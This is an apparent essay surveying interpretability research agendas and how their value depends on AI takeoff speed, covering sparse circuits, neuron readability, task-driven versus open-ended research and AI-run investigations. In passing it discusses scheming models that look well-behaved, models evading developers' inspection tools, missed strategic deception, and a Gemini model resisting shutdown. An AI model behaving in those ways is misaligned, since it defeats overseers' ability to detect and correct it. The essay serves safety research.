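Researchers on another project studied what models learn from being trained to reason. They compared a reasoning model with its base model and found that their predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. Given the "Wait", the base model could continue fairly well. So the researchers let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage.

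That suggests the training had largely taught the model when to use abilities it already had. If later training works the same way, tools that researchers develop on one generation are more likely to work on the next. But this is one result on 2025 models, and it could stop holding during takeoff if AI researchers invent very different training methods.

Researchers can do much of this work on open models, and AI agents can run the experiments. Developers can test each conclusion on stronger models in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one they would have to rely on conclusions from weaker models. That is risky, but better than training ten models in a row with no idea how their training generalises. Insights about generalisation are also among the most useful for building more capable AI, so this research may have a larger hidden downside than work on monitors.

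### The case for complete understanding

Four days after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, made the opposite case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares partial methods to looking for a software bug by printing a few values at a time, which reveals only a little with each printout and can give a misleading overall picture. A programmer who switches to a debugger, which can show every step of the program, often finds several false assumptions at once. Gao expects a full understanding of a network to help in the same way, especially where two explanations predict identical behaviour. For example, a well-behaved model and a scheming one could look the same from outside until the scheming one acted.

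Gao also argues that people who understand today's models will notice when their assumptions stop holding. This argument is strongest in a fast takeoff, when developers may have no time to learn from failure.

The main evidence that such understanding is possible comes from circuit sparsity. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuit contained over two dozen attention heads, which move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of more than 1,500, and the explanation didn't even cover the layers that contain the neurons.

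Gao's team instead trains new models in which most connections are zero, so each part can interact with only a few others. The team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity in these models with about six channels and neurons, over 200 times fewer. A person can often fully understand such a circuit in a day.

Gao's team also tests its circuits slightly more strictly than the 2022 researchers did. It replaces the activity of everything outside the circuit with an average and checks whether the model still behaves the same way. The 2022 researchers averaged over examples of the same task, so the averages could still contain clues about it. Gao's team averages over general training text, which removes most of those clues.

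These results are impressive for small models. However, the team built the networks to be simple, and Gao accepts that the method itself can't scale to the most advanced models. Even in a sparse model, a randomly chosen neuron is usually much harder to interpret than the neurons in the circuits the team isolates. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding so far devised. Gao sees this as an opportunity, because the field can measure its progress by passing steadily harder tests.

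Gao hopes researchers can first build a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. Studying it would teach them how to build an interpretable GPT-2, and so on. Short timelines are a serious problem for this plan because each step depends on the last and the leading models of 2026 are many steps away. DeepMind's team also doubts the starting point, and holds projects on models as small as GPT-2 Small to a higher standard because their findings may not carry over to larger models.

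One commenter on Gao's essay questioned whether complete understanding is possible. A capable model contains more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Letting a person look up the relevant details for each question doesn't fully solve this, since something elsewhere in the network might invalidate the answer. If the goal is only an answer more reliable than those from other methods, the commenter saw little reason to call that goal ambitious. A practical obstacle is that when researchers switch off part of a network, other parts sometimes take over its function, which makes the experiment hard to interpret.

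Another commenter defended the ambitious approach, arguing that partial methods are more limited because models come under pressure to evade any tool that developers act on. A tool based on deeper understanding might withstand more of that pressure, and would help developers correct a problem at its source. This is close to the worst-case inspection that a fast takeoff requires, but complete understanding is also least likely to arrive in time if takeoff is fast.

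Narrower versions could be ready sooner. Gao suggests linking a sparse model to an existing one for a small range of text, so that researchers fully understand only that part of the existing model's behaviour. For example, a complete account of what leads a model to report its own mistakes would be valuable even if no one yet understood how it writes poetry. Researchers would still have to check that nothing outside the part they understand affects the result.

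### Are networks more readable than researchers thought?

The long-term goal may have come closer in 2026. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this was mostly an illusion caused by poor tools and flaws in early designs. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the original evidence for such neurons.

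In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an earlier model. Many neurons that appear to do unrelated things developed by extending from one idea to the next. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then the phrase "do it yourself".

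If this is right, researchers can skip training a second network to untangle the first, and AI agents can start examining neurons directly. That would help most in a fast takeoff, when there may be no time to train and check a large autoencoder for each new model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a related Goodfire result on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their neurons for each word. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised such a model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so researchers may be able to ignore most of the activity at any moment.

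The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how far researchers look into a neuron's weaker responses, and Cammarata calls the account a working hypothesis. As testingthewaters points out, nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results extend to their unpublished designs. Researchers who know what each neuron responds to are also still far from knowing how millions of them produce a decision. Still, the work has interested people who could fund much more of it. OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

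Cammarata's results also bear on whether developers could build readable networks on purpose. DeepMind's team sees no sign that methods for doing this will become efficient enough to use on the most advanced models. But Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an old image-recognition network whose last layer had been almost unreadable, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. The retraining kept the model's size and training data the same but added design improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep networks learn. In this case at least, readability was a side effect of those improvements and took no extra effort.

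If readable designs do turn out to be less capable, takeoff speed largely determines whether developers will adopt them. At the pace of late 2026, a design that halved a model's time horizon would set its developer back 3.6 months. A company might accept that delay during a takeoff lasting years, especially if its rivals did the same, but it is unlikely to redesign its models during a four-month takeoff. Researchers working on readable designs therefore have to persuade developers before takeoff, and the easiest useful step may be to measure the readability of designs that developers are already considering.

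### Whether task scores crowd out understanding

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders in early 2024. The team had a score to improve for how well an autoencoder could rebuild a model's activations in readable form. But nobody knew what a better score would let them do, and Nanda reports learning little in six months of this work. The team made progress when it began asking what the technique was useful for.

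Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that this way of choosing projects steers people away from the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone limited themselves to plans that would produce results within ten years. In AI's first decades, researchers were trying to understand how thinking works. Ngo argues that with the rise of deep learning, they largely set that question aside to improve scores that were easier to measure. He warns that interpretability researchers who judge everything by task performance could do the same, and end up with tools that work for reasons nobody knows.

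Ngo also worried that work on narrow problems might drift towards collecting evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders, without making any model safer. Rohin Shah of DeepMind answered that most progress in the world comes from incremental work, and that methods such as monitoring a model's reasoning could prevent a catastrophe. Ngo didn't deny that such work might help, but thought that would take luck.

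DeepMind's team concedes that the biggest insights may come from open-ended research, and wants some of the field to pursue it. But the team expects too many researchers to choose it anyway, because many find it more appealing. It recommends that researchers pause after about two weeks of exploration to decide whether to continue and to look for a task that would confirm their findings.

As a rough illustration, suppose one idea in ten would work. A group that spends six months on each idea tries two a year and has a 19% chance of at least one success. A group that drops unpromising ideas after two weeks tries 26 a year and has a 94% chance, ignoring the time it needs to develop the good ones. If the early check wrongly discards nine out of ten good ideas, that chance falls to 23%, which is still slightly better than 19%. Frequent checks are therefore better unless valuable ideas almost never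 look promising early on, which is more or less what Ngo believes about breakthroughs.

The work of Lindsey's team offers some support for both sides. According to DeepMind's essay, the team starts from an interesting question, tries whatever comes to mind, and uses tasks mainly to confirm the result. The Sonnet 4.5 study began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. In another project, the team spent a month or two on the vague question of what a model's "Assistant" character is. They eventually found a direction in the activations that represented this character, then tested whether strengthening it made the model harder to jailbreak. DeepMind's team admits that this project might have failed if Lindsey's team had looked for a task at the start. But it also notes that Lindsey's team can examine new models before almost anyone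 else, which makes aimless exploration much more likely to find something.

Short timelines weaken Ngo's argument without refuting it. A breakthrough reduces risk only after other people have turned it into a tool and developers have adopted it, and a discovery in 2029 may be too late for a takeoff in 2028. Test scores can be misleading at any takeoff speed, though. DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that explicitly admit they are about to lie. It would score perfectly on a badly chosen test but miss real strategic deception. Researchers in a slow takeoff have a good chance of discovering this before it matters, but with short timelines and a fast takeoff, they need to spend more of their effort now looking for flaws in their own tests.

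### Does AI labour rescue the long-term bet?

One of Gao's supporters thought an ambitious project should count as promising if it could produce something useful "given 10 years of effort, plus maybe lots of AI labour". The AI labour could make such a project viable even if timelines are short. But it could also make today's work on the project pointless, if AI systems would soon redo that work in an afternoon.

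Which of these happens depends on how much of the work has to be done in order. Suppose a full account of neural networks requires ten steps, each building on the last, and that each step takes people a year but would take AI systems a month once takeoff begins.

| Scenario | Steps people finish first | Steps AI has time for | Finished with early work? | Finished without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
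| Takeoff in 2 years, lasting 24 months | 2 | 24 | Yes | Yes |
| Takeoff in 2 years, lasting 4 months | 2 | 4 | No | No |
| Takeoff in 8 years, lasting 24 months | 8 | 24 | Yes | Yes |
| Takeoff in 8 years, lasting 4 months | 8 | 4 | Yes | No |

Early work determines whether the research succeeds only when timelines are long and takeoff is fast. In a slow takeoff, AI completes the research with or without early work, which only brings the result forward by two or eight months. That could still be valuable if the most dangerous models arrive partway through. If takeoff is soon and fast, two steps of early work are not enough.

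The last of these conclusions depends on how many steps remain. If only six remained, two from people and four from AI would be just enough, and early work would be decisive in the scenario where it looked useless. Results like Cammarata's may remove whole steps, so they could change the value of the long-term bet a lot. If AI needed two months per step instead of one, the fast takeoffs would allow only two AI steps. Early work would then still be just enough with eight years to prepare, but far too little with two.

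The example also assumes that each step is correct before the next begins. An error in the third step could waste all the work after it, and a large AI workforce would build on the error faster than people could find it. So AI labour helps most with the parts of the ambitious agenda that a computer can check. Gao describes one such check for explanations of features. An AI uses only the written explanation to predict how active a feature should be. Researchers then replace the network's real values with the predicted ones and test whether it still performs as well. A vague or wrong explanation should make it perform worse.

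On balance, the prospect of AI labour is a good reason to expect someone to eventually attempt full decomposition at scale, but a weaker reason to spend the next two years labelling parts of small networks by hand. People working on the ambitious agenda now would probably do better to design checks that AI systems can't easily cheat and work out which steps depend on one another.

### Test sets and the tools around them

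Such checks belong to the last kind of project, test sets and infrastructure for automated research. DeepMind's team considers teaching agents to do interpretability one of the settings that are useful from several points of view. It also values datasets and shared software that unblock other people's work, provided their makers have first identified a real obstacle. That condition is sensible because test sets are easy to build, and most will measure something that doesn't matter.

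Finished investigations can supply problems with known answers for testing AI agents that do interpretability research. DeepMind's team has shown why Gemini resisted shutdown, so it could give an agent the same model and behaviour and ask it to find the cause and predict which change to the prompt will stop it. The Russian replies of early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 would make another good problem, since researchers traced them to faulty training examples. These problems are more realistic than planted flaws, and an agent's results on a few dozen of them would be good evidence of whether to trust its explanation of a new incident. The problems would have to stay private so that agents couldn't memorise the solutions.

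If takeoff is slow, a root-cause investigation mainly helps developers fix the model concerned. In a fast takeoff, that model will soon be obsolete, but developers can still use the solved case to test AI investigators and see which ones make mistakes and what kind. For that, companies would need to keep the model, the transcripts and the evidence that settled the question, as well as their conclusions, in a form that an agent can work through from the beginning.

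Researchers outside the leading companies can contribute more here than to monitors for the newest models. They can build and check problems on open models, using the natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released, and the companies can then run the same kinds of problem privately on their own systems. Academic work on how training generalises can follow a similar path. Outsiders can also study full decomposition without special access, since the steps Gao proposes start with small models. But they need a reason to expect that takeoff will either start more than two or three years from now or last long enough for AI to complete the remaining steps.
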